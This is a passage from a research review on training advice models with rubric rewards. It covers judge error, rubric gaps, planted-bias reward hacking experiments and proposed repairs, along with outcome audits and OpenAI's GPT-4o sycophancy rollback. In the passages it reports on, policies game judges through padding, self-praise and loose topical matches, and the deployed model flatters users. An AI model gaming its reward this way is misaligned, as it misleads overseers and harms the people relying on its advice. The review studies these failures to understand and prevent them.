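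The deletion rule could remove exactly the criteria an expert would add. Suppose a financial adviser's criterion requires the model to ask when the client will need the money. If the stronger model asks this in one of five answers and the weaker model in one of three, the difference is 0.20 − 0.33 = −0.13. The rule deletes the criterion because the stronger model usually omits this question.

### A small gain on 81 prompts

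In a small experiment reported in *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on about 320 prompts with complex instructions. Experts had written an average of 7.4 criteria for each prompt, and a Gemini model scored the responses against them. On 81 further prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795.

The researchers tested ten checkpoints on those 81 prompts and reported the best one. A checkpoint can come first partly by luck on those prompts. Their figures imply that the measured change has a standard error of about 0.017. If training had no effect and the ten checkpoints varied independently by that amount, the best would still look about 0.026 better on average. Checkpoints from one run tend to resemble each other, so the real bias is probably smaller, but it could account for a good part of the 0.039 gain. The reported p-value of 0.032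 does not correct for choosing the best checkpoint.

The same judge marked the answers in training and in the test. When Rao and Callison-Burch generated new answers and had a GPT model mark them, the gain shrank to 0.023, with a confidence interval that included zero. This could reflect the new judge, the new answers or both. Testing on prompts held back until the end would have removed the selection problem, and marking the same answers with both judges would have shown how far the gain depended on the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch also didn't train a copy of the model on a different reward, so the experiment can't show that these criteria were better than an alternative.

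### Which behaviours changed

A single benchmark score can hide changes that a client would notice, so the table lists the behaviours that the experiments measured separately. It also includes refusals from Mu and colleagues' comparison of human ratings and rules.

| Behaviour | Raised by | Lowered by |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Penalties for wrong claims: PubMedQA from 64.8% to 71.6% (Zhu and colleagues) | Agreed criteria with yes-or-no verdicts: PubMedQA from 76.4% to 64.8% (Zhu and colleagues) |
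| Completeness, as content requirements met | Checklists: from 60.0% to 66.4% (Viswanathan and colleagues) | Skywork's learned preferences: from 60.0% to 52.8% (Viswanathan and colleagues) |
| Length | No clear comparison | Penalties for wrong claims: from 5,223 to 4,738 tokens (Zhu and colleagues) |
| Hedging | Not measured separately | Not measured separately |
| Questions asked | Not measured separately | Not measured separately |
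| Refusals of acceptable requests | Human safety ratings: 15.3%, against 1.9% with helpfulness data only (Mu and colleagues) | Rules in place of human safety ratings: 3.0% against 15.3% (Mu and colleagues) |

Hedging and asking questions are central to good advice. HealthBench has criteria for both, but the overall scores in these experiments combine them with all the other criteria. A policy could therefore gain several points by adding facts while asking fewer questions. Counting the questions in a sample of answers before and after training would take little work, and it would show whether the trained model is more likely to ask the retiree about his income.

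### The missing comparison between lay raters and experts

No published experiment appears to have trained one adviser on lay preferences and another on expert preferences with everything else equal, which would be the most direct test of how the choice of rater changes advice. Existing experiments come close, but none had a matched group of lay raters. Gunjal and colleagues compared physicians' criteria with generated ones, Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists with learned preferences, and Vanguard's researchers added an expert-derived rubric to an automatic reward.

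MultiPref would be a good starting point because both groups have already labelled the same pairs. A developer could train one reward model on each group's labels, then use each reward model to train a copy of the same policy. The two policies might turn out much alike, since the questions are general and the groups seldom chose opposite winners. Specialised questions would be a better test, but they would require paying for new labels.

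The experiment would also need two separate groups of experts, with a separate policy trained on each group's feedback. Experts often disagree, so these two policies would differ somewhat, and only a larger difference between the lay and expert policies would suggest that expertise had an effect. Lay raters and experts should both choose between pairs of answers, or both write criteria if rubrics are the method being studied, so that only the raters differ. Experts who took no part in the training could then judge the final answers without knowing which policy produced them.

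## Experiments in which rubric scores rise and answers get worse

In most of the training runs described so far, test scores rose along with the reward. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI reported runs in which the reward rose but the answers got worse, and they distinguished two causes. The first is judge error, where the judge model marks a criterion as met when it is not. The second is a gap in the rubric, where the judge applies every criterion correctly but none covers what is wrong with the answer. Using a better judge can reduce judge error but does not close gaps in the rubric.

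### A weak judge and a strong one

The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection of criteria written by language models. In each subject, a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, provided the reward for one copy, and a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, provided it for another. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on the training.

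The two judges did not look very different before training. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the strong judge on 92%. On a separate set of answers with verdicts from medical experts, the weak judge had a macro-F1 of 76.3, the strong judge 80.2, and the panel members between 79.7 and 80.9. The panel is therefore about as close to the experts as the strong judge is, so its verdicts are a second opinion rather than ground truth.

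Every 25 updates, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous check. They then calculated how much of this new credit the panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 40 points and all three panel models reject 10 points' worth, the rate is 25%. The rate probably understates the problem, because a credit counts as rejected only if all three models reject it.

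| Subject | Exploitation rate, weak judge | Exploitation rate, strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The rate can rise because false credits become more common or because real improvements become rarer. Both may have happened in the medical run with the weak judge. The panel's rubric score for that policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36, while the training reward kept rising. The policy still met more criteria than the untrained model did.

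Results on HealthBench were similar. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6%. The exploitation rate under the weak judge also rose by about 25 percentage points in larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, a much larger difference than one would expect from their initial agreement rates. GRPO training magnifies a judge's errors because it reinforces the answers that benefit from them.

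### How a judge credits what is missing

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to describe and sort 53,447 false credits by type. The examples below are invented.

| Judge error | Share | Criterion | Answer that gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-met compound criterion | 36.0% | Asks the retiree about his income and his debts | Asks only about his income |
| Content inferred but never stated | 34.6% | Tells the patient to stop taking ibuprofen | Mentions that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure |
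| Loose topical match | 29.4% | States that the tenant has 14 days to appeal | Explains that tenants can appeal and that deadlines are strict |

The strong judge made fewer errors, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Both judges gave credit for half-met compound criteria, although their instructions required every part to be met. Splitting such criteria in two would probably help, but it would not give the tenant the missing deadline.

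*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) directly tested whether credit depends on the required content. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving the general remarks around it. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8% of the time. In one example, a heart patient asks how often to have check-ups and whether the schedule varies by region. The criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives, but an answer that says only that guidelines differ between regions gets the credit without asking this or giving a schedule.

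A model made the deletions, so some of the required content may have survived. Still, 82% is very high for a judge that gave false credit on only about 10% of all criteria when Mahmoud and colleagues tested it on ordinary answers. GPT-4o-mini seems much easier to mislead with answers that discuss the right subject but leave out the required point, and a policy can drift towards such answers during training.

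Physician-written criteria did not prevent this. Fan and Yoon trained an eight-billion-parameter model on HealthBench conversations with the physicians' criteria, using each of these judges in turn. The training reward rose while the scores from three stronger judges fell overall. Good criteria can't make up for a judge that applies them incorrectly, but the decline isn't inevitable, since other researchers have improved HealthBench scores by training on the same criteria.

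### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, a judge's errors are mixed together, and nobody knows exactly when a policy starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted errors deliberately in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their training environment, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to the reward whenever a second judge detects a chosen habit. The habits were using certain words, adding phrases of blessing, praising one's own answer and following a set layout. The researchers tested each habit on medical conversations and on general instructions.

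Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, after 68 to 478 training steps. On HealthBench, the untrained four-billion-parameter model scored 42.8. Training without a planted bias raised its score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The bonus was large, since the researchers counted any answer with an ordinary score above 0.5 as successful. Natural biases may well do less damage than this planted one.

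Policies found a habit sooner if it already tended to appear in good answers. On general instructions, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, and the policy began exploiting them after 116 steps. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and the policy began exploiting it after 478 steps. Only six runs support this pattern, but if it holds more widely, a medical policy would easily pick up the habit of giving stock advice to see a doctor, because many good answers include it.

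A general benchmark can miss this kind of damage. On Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers, the self-praising policy trained on general instructions scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. The benchmark's judge may also rate self-praising answers more highly.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for gaps in the rubric. They had the three panel models compare the original model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. On 432 prompts, the panel reached a majority both with and without the rubric. On 304 of these, it chose the trained policy with the rubric and the original model without it.

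The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric. The last column gives the changes when the policy answered HealthBench's questions instead.

| Quality | Original | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
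| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

When the panel judged without the rubric, its instructions put the trained policy's long answers at a disadvantage. The panel had to count false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. The trained policy's answers were almost three times as long as the original model's (5,778 characters against 2,086). A patient who wanted a thorough answer might have chosen differently.

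The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, though it also partly reflects length. The scale was based on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two incorrect claims and a 3 for three or four. In a separate analysis of answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria contained more false claims, but false claims did not make up a larger share of the total. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. The added mistakes still matter in advice, since one wrong dose can harm a patient even if the rest of the answer is correct.

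### Why adding material pays

To look for an explanation, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 of the medical rubrics. Criteria met by including something (presence-based) made up 90.2% of the weight, and those met by avoiding something (absence-based) made up 8.6%. In HealthBench the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%, partly because some of its criteria carry negative points.

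During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The panel's safety rating nevertheless fell slightly, which suggests that most of the added disclaimers did not make the advice safer.

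Rubric writers can't foresee every way an answer might mislead, and even a general criterion against errors gives limited protection. Suppose a rubric gives four points to an answer with no errors, and each extra paragraph has a 40% chance of meeting a five-point criterion and a 20% chance of introducing a false claim. The first extra paragraph gains 2 points on average and loses 0.8. An answer loses all four points with its first error, so further errors don't lower its score.

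This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is correlational because nobody in the study changed the balance of criteria and retrained the model. Each setting had only one training run, the training rubrics were machine-generated, and language models, which may share blind spots, made all the comparisons. The effect was also much weaker on HealthBench, although the policy had not trained on HealthBench's criteria. The study therefore does not show how far a policy trained on physicians' rubrics would decline in the same way.

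### The same reversal in repeated runs

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports repeated training runs, which the Scale AI study lacked. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model three times on RubricHub's medical prompts, with a different judge. The average score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physicians' criteria, such as whether an answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care.

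A policy trained on rubrics responded to a prompt that said only "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters, and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Two judge models that were given no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of pairs. In creative and professional writing, however, both judges almost always preferred the trained policy. Training on rubrics can work well where extra material does little harm.

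The paper attributes this to the weighted sum, which lets easy criteria make up for a missed decision. To test this, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming one more relevant item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy could therefore leave out the key advice, mention one extra test and still earn a much higher reward.

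### Repairs for judge error

A stronger judge is the simplest fix. It lowered the exploitation rate and limited the side effects of gaps in the rubric. When answers were rated without the rubric, overall quality fell by 0.95 points after training with the strong judge and by 2.26 points with the weak one. In science, the drops were 0.31 and 1.65 points. But even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model.

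Fan and Yoon address this by requiring the judge to look for evidence. For each criterion, their judge gives separate scores for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether the available evidence supports that content. The credit is the lowest of the three scores, so an answer gets little credit for content it lacks. The method also tests whether the policy's answer contains the facts by having a small reader model answer factual questions from that answer alone. It periodically rewrites vague criteria, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location".

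| Four-billion-parameter policy | PubMedQA | HealthBench-Hard, accuracy criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.6% | 8.8 |
| GRPO with a fixed rubric | 72.4% | 10.6 |
| Dr. GRPO, without the evidence checks | 76.6% | 13.3 |
| MetaRubric | 78.4% | 13.0 |

MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO on both tests, but so did Dr. GRPO, which changes only how the algorithm turns rewards into updates. Removing the evidence checks from MetaRubric lowered its HealthBench-Hard score by 1.2 points, while freezing the criteria and their weights lowered it by 3.2. Each condition had one run, so these differences are uncertain. The rewriting changed about 45% of HealthBench's criteria. Another model checked that each new version kept the original meaning, but a developer who had paid physicians for the originals would probably want physicians to check the changes.

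### Repairs for gaps in the rubric

Adding more absence-based criteria would be the most direct way to correct the imbalance, but the evidence for them is mixed. Removing the generated pitfalls made no difference in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, whereas Zhu and colleagues improved accuracy by penalising wrong content. The quality and scoring of such criteria may matter more than their number.

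*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changed how the criteria combine. Its method, ProRubric, sorts a prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the steps of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding what to do next. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. In the experiment with edited answers, adding an unnecessary high-risk test had raised the ordinary reward by 0.3 points, but it lowered the ProRubric reward by 5.8 points.

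The policy trained with ProRubric scored 36.8 on the separate physicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 for the policy trained with the weighted sum. The untrained model scored 54.1, so ProRubric recovered 38% of the loss. Asking the judge for a single mark on the whole rubric recovered nearly 40%, so most of the benefit may come from no longer adding up separate points. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results with a single mark for the whole rubric. Cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost nothing.

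Plain imitation did better on these measures. A copy of the model trained on RubricHub's example answers, without reinforcement learning, scored above the untrained model on the separate physicians' criteria and matched ProRubric on the main HealthBench score, at about 35. But its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 65.2% to 59.5%. Imitation had been the weakest method in Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench experiment, and the quality of the example answers may explain the difference.

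Another approach is to look for loopholes in the rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious flaw. In the paper's simplest example, the answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A second model confirms that the flaw matters, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

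The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics generated in one step. The researchers then trained three small policies on general chat requests, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The repaired rubrics came first on every measure that adjusted for length or formatting. This is only indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because the study did not track hacking during training.

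For the retiree's question, the attacking model might write an answer that asks for all the right facts and then recommends the fund anyway. But an error about the fund's daily reset could survive every round if none of the models can recognise it. Asking a financial adviser to write some of the attacking answers would be sensible.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests generated rubrics on questions that the supplied evidence can't settle, where the honest response is to say so. On 45 cases selected for difficulty, adversarial answers exploited at least 36% of the rubrics from every generator tested. They exploited none of the rubrics that faithfully followed a list of permitted and prohibited claims. These figures depend heavily on the checker. Different checker configurations gave exploitation rates of 33.3%, 66.7% and 75.6% on the same rubrics from one generator, with the same adversarial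 answers and judge's scores. The same caution applies to the Scale AI panel's exploitation rates.

A developer can also add criteria during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) does this at each step by comparing answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier or untrained version. A language model turns the differences into about eight new criteria for the prompt. If the policy has started to praise its own answers, the comparison can reveal this and a new criterion can discourage it.

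Rezaei and colleagues prove that the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric, so adding those criteria lowers the limit on the error. Their method improved results by up to 8% over fixed human-written rubrics on general and scientific questions, but they did not test it on medical, legal or financial advice. They instruct the model not to add criteria from its own knowledge, so comparing two answers can't reveal that the daily reset is missing if neither mentions it.

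### Slowing the decline or stopping before it

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave the criteria unchanged but ignore a random selection of them at each training step. All the answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. If the policy opens every answer with a neat summary to satisfy a criterion about organisation, the summary earns no reward at steps that ignore that criterion.

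Suppose one answer leads its group by six points because of a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of six criteria. If each criterion is dropped half the time, both leads average three points. But the first answer keeps either all six points or none, while the second keeps between two and four about 78% of the time. Answers that are better on many criteria therefore give a steadier signal than answers that depend on a single criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

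They trained an eight-billion-parameter policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked it with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. The peak is the highest score from the stronger judge, and the late score is the average of that judge's scores over steps 400 to 600.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, late | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria at every step | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
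| About half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but barely raised the medical peak. Stopping the ordinary medical run at its best checkpoint, around step 240, would have given a better policy than late training with dropout did. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a late medical score 0.5 points below the ordinary run's. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most also did worse, at 27.0. Each condition was run only once.

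Both judges marked answers against the same list, so these results mainly concern judge error. Dropout can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. It would also be risky to use on a rule that an answer must never break, because the policy could break the rule without penalty at every step that left it out. A developer could avoid this by applying dropout only to the weighted criteria and enforcing such rules as gates at every step.

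To know when to stop training, you need a sign that the answers have stopped improving, and the training reward doesn't provide one. A stronger judge can, but Claude Sonnet costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that uses only the policy. They have the policy write an answer with the rubric in the prompt, then measure how much the answer's probability under the policy falls when the rubric is removed. The drop shrinks as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric.

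This signal, called the self-internalization gap, closely tracked the panel's rubric score in all four main runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). In the medical run with the weak judge, both were at their best at step 250. But the practical gain was small. Across three sizes of medical policy, choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost between 0.45% and 1.81% of the panel's best score, and choosing by the new signal lost at most 0.13%.

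The signal helps with judge error but can't be used to find gaps in the rubric, because it measures progress towards answers written with access to that rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the signal kept improving until the end of training, but at that point judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

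## Evidence from outcomes and from systems in use

Judges that ignored the rubric could find problems it had missed, but they still judged advice by reading it. Clients care about what happens after they follow it. Few studies measure that, and only one of the studies discussed here also changed a model's reward and then compared the model's advice with real results.

### A model trained to advise businesses

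*GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues, 2026) describes how Intuit, the American company that makes the accounting software QuickBooks, trained a model to recommend ways for businesses to raise their gross profit. Gross profit is sales minus the direct cost of what was sold. The model, Qwen3.5-27B, reads a summary of a business's revenue, costs, suppliers and products, then gives one recommendation, its reasoning and a numerical estimate of the effect.

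The researchers didn't want the model to imitate past business decisions, since owners often make these with incomplete information. They used GRPO with twelve answers per prompt instead. The judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, marked each answer against ten yes-or-no criteria, and the reward was the share that the answer met. To meet all ten, an answer had to:

- cite a figure from the records and name a specific supplier, account or item;
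- propose something the owner could do at once, without further analysis;
- take all its facts from the records;
- point out a pattern that isn't obvious and acknowledge the main risk;
- put a figure on the expected effect, base that figure on the records and get its direction right;
- target something large enough to change gross profit.

Under an eleventh criterion, advice that would seriously harm the business, such as dropping its main source of revenue, scored zero on quality regardless of how it did on the other ten.

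A judge can check most of these criteria by comparing the answer with the records, but has no special ability to predict whether the advice would work. Because the criteria require immediate action, an answer that tells the owner to find something out first also earns no point for that criterion, even though an adviser with a duty of suitability might have to give that answer.

Two penalties dealt with other problems. One lowered the reward by up to 0.2 when reasoning exceeded a set length, because in early runs the reasoning had grown until the model stopped producing usable answers. The other gave a score of −0.5 to any answer in an unreadable format. Harmful advice in the right format scored higher than that, so GRPO would have reinforced the harmful advice in a group with enough unreadable answers.

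### Checking the advice against past accounts

A rising reward might only have meant that the model had learned to give advice that Claude Opus 4.5 rated highly. The researchers therefore audited the advice in three steps, using records of what businesses had done and how their profits had changed.

1. A different language model matches each recommendation to one of 60 business actions. Raising prices could be one. Advice that matches none of them drops out.
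2. For each action, the researchers estimate from the records how much it changed the yearly growth of gross profit, compared with taking some other action.
3. Each recommendation receives the estimate for its action, and the average over all of a model's recommendations is that model's estimated lift.

The second step needs care because businesses that raise their prices may already be growing faster than others. One neural network predicts from a business's records how likely it was to take the action (*e*). Another predicts its growth with the action (*μ*₁) and without it (*μ*₀). Each business in the records then contributes

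$$\phi = (\mu_1 - \mu_0) + \frac{A}{e}\,(Y - \mu_1) - \frac{1-A}{1-e}\,(Y - \mu_0)$$

where *Y* is its actual growth, and *A* is 1 if it took the action and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the network predicts that a bakery will grow by 8% if it raises prices and by 5% if it doesn't, and that the bakery had a 50% chance of raising them. It does raise them, and grows by 10%. The predicted effect is 3 percentage points, the correction adds (10 − 8)/0.5 = 4, and the bakery contributes 7. Statisticians call this kind of estimate doubly robust, because on average it is correct if either network is.

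For each action, the researchers grouped businesses into ten bands by how likely they were to take it, then averaged these contributions within each band. Only 49 of the 60 actions had enough data. A new recommendation receives the average for its action and band.

| Model | Rubric score (out of 10) | Estimated lift | Advice with a negative estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained | 9.514 | 0.0228 | 15.5% |
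| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.365 | 0.0104 | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.982 | −0.0025 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.949 | 0.0082 | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.712 | 0.0028 | 32.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.457 | 0.0170 | 19.4% |

Training raised the estimated lift by 0.0058, or 34%, to 0.0228. If the records express growth as a fraction, a lift of 0.0228 means about 2.3 percentage points of extra growth in gross profit. The reward did not use this measure. The worst tenth of the advice also improved, from an average effect of −0.094 to −0.073. This is some of the better evidence that training on a rubric reward can improve outcomes as well as rubric scores.

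Across different models, however, the rubric predicted the estimated lift poorly. The untrained model came last on the rubric but second in the audit. Claude Opus 4.5, which was also the judge, marked its own advice as meeting about nine of the ten criteria, yet the estimated lift was slightly negative. The rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.26, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship, though six models are too few to measure it well.

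Ben Shoham and colleagues emphasise that their model's lift was about twice that of the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Qwen model was already 0.0066 ahead before training, which is more than half of that lead. They also credit the harm gate with reducing the share of advice with a negative estimated effect, but they didn't train a copy without the gate, so the other criteria may have caused the reduction.

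### Why the audit cannot prove that the advice worked

No business in the audit followed the model's advice. The estimates come from businesses that chose their own actions, often for reasons that their accounts don't show. A café might raise its prices because its only rival has closed. Its profits then grow, mostly because it gains the rival's customers, but the audit attributes that growth to the price rise. The two networks can adjust for differences that appear in the records, such as revenue and costs, but double robustness doesn't help when neither network has the relevant information.

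The audit also leaves out the details of each action. Raising prices by 3% and by 30% could count as the same action, although one might be sensible and the other ruinous. Much of the rubric rewards these details (figures, named suppliers, acknowledged risks), so the two rankings disagree partly because they measure different parts of the advice. A model could do well in the audit by choosing promising kinds of action, even if it got the specifics wrong.

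The confidence interval for the trained model's lift, 0.0211 to 0.0246, covers only the variation between five rounds of sampling. Every round used the same table of estimated effects, so errors in that table don't widen the interval. The average also excludes advice that fits none of the 60 actions, which would overstate the lift of a model whose more unusual advice was bad.

Ben Shoham and colleagues present the audit as a complement to the rubric and make no claim about realised profits. They leave evaluation by financial experts to future work, so nobody has checked whether an accountant would endorse the trained model's recommendations. A trial that gave the advice to randomly chosen businesses would provide much stronger evidence, but the researchers did not have one.

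### When user ratings joined the reward

A company with millions of users can learn about its advice more cheaply from their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI added these ratings to the reward for an update of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

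The ratings were a reasonable addition, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the ratings and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward, which had limited flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen without any change to the primary reward. A user plans to leave a secure job tomorrow. The primary reward gives 0.8 to an answer that questions the plan and 0.5 to one that applauds it, while user ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the questioning answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.58. At 40%, the applauding answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.60, and training would push the model towards applause.

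OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. These testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written guidelines well, and they were judging the model's general behaviour, not checking medical or financial advice as a professional would. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it shared a weakness with the new reward and was a poor check on it.

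OpenAI's Model Spec, its written policy on how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged flattery. But no pre-release test measured flattery, so the rule did not stop the launch. OpenAI has since promised to add such tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user ratings look good. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

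OpenAI named user ratings as a likely contributor to the incident, in what it described as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI published no figures that separate the causes. Still, its assessment carries some weight because the company had every version of the model and an obvious interest in finding the cause.

### Good answers and poor decisions

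Users can also make poor decisions with a model that can produce the right answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults short medical scenarios. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

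When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They chose the right course about as often as the control group did, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

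Information was lost at two points in the conversations. In a sample of 30, 16 opened with only part of the information the model needed, and users supplied more later in only seven of those. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their rate when tested alone. Many users then left the condition out of their final answer. When a model did mention a relevant condition, the user answered correctly in at most about half of conversations.

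The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% were right. The conditions that users finally listed were right 38.7% of the time, so users were hardly better than chance at picking the good suggestions. This matters for rubrics made up mostly of presence-based criteria, because an answer that lists four possible conditions will meet more of those criteria than an answer that names one, but the reader then has to choose among the four.

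Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two users described very similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Ordinary tests didn't predict these failures. Bean and colleagues selected questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and found several cases where a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients chose the right course of action in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%. Their results on a scenario only weakly predicted how often real people chose the right course of action, and didn't predict how often they named a relevant condition.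 A developer who trains an adviser in conversations with simulated patients, as Baichuan does with its newer system, may therefore be preparing it for users who communicate much better than real ones.

The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and a person in pain might read more carefully or panic. The models date from 2024. Newer ones would do better on the exam questions, but Bean and colleagues think it unclear whether that would help users. One of the researchers writes in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of patient triage with newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

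Cotte and colleagues reported more favourable results for a symptom-assessment platform, which reduced patients' uncertainty and led them to use healthcare more appropriately (summarised by Xi, 2026, in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*). The platform may not have been a language model, so the study is weak evidence about chatbots, but it suggests that the failures in the British experiment aren't inevitable when lay people consult software.

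Google has tested a chatbot that took medical histories from 98 real patients at one hospital. Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, although they corrected or supplemented as many as six (Live Well News, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*, 2026). With no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. The study had no comparison group and was funded by Google's parent company. Taking a history is also an easier task than giving advice.

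### Clinicians with a model at their side

Clinicians don't always benefit from a useful suggestion, although they should be better than lay people at recognising one. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises a 2024 trial with 50 physicians in which access to a model didn't significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone.

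The largest field studies come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. Penda's first electronic aid used decision trees to remind staff of national guidelines. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that the aid, together with other improvements, raised adherence from 40% to over 90% within a year. Written rules can therefore work very well for the conditions they cover. But Penda's decision trees covered only some common conditions, and problems remained in how staff took histories, diagnosed and treated patients.

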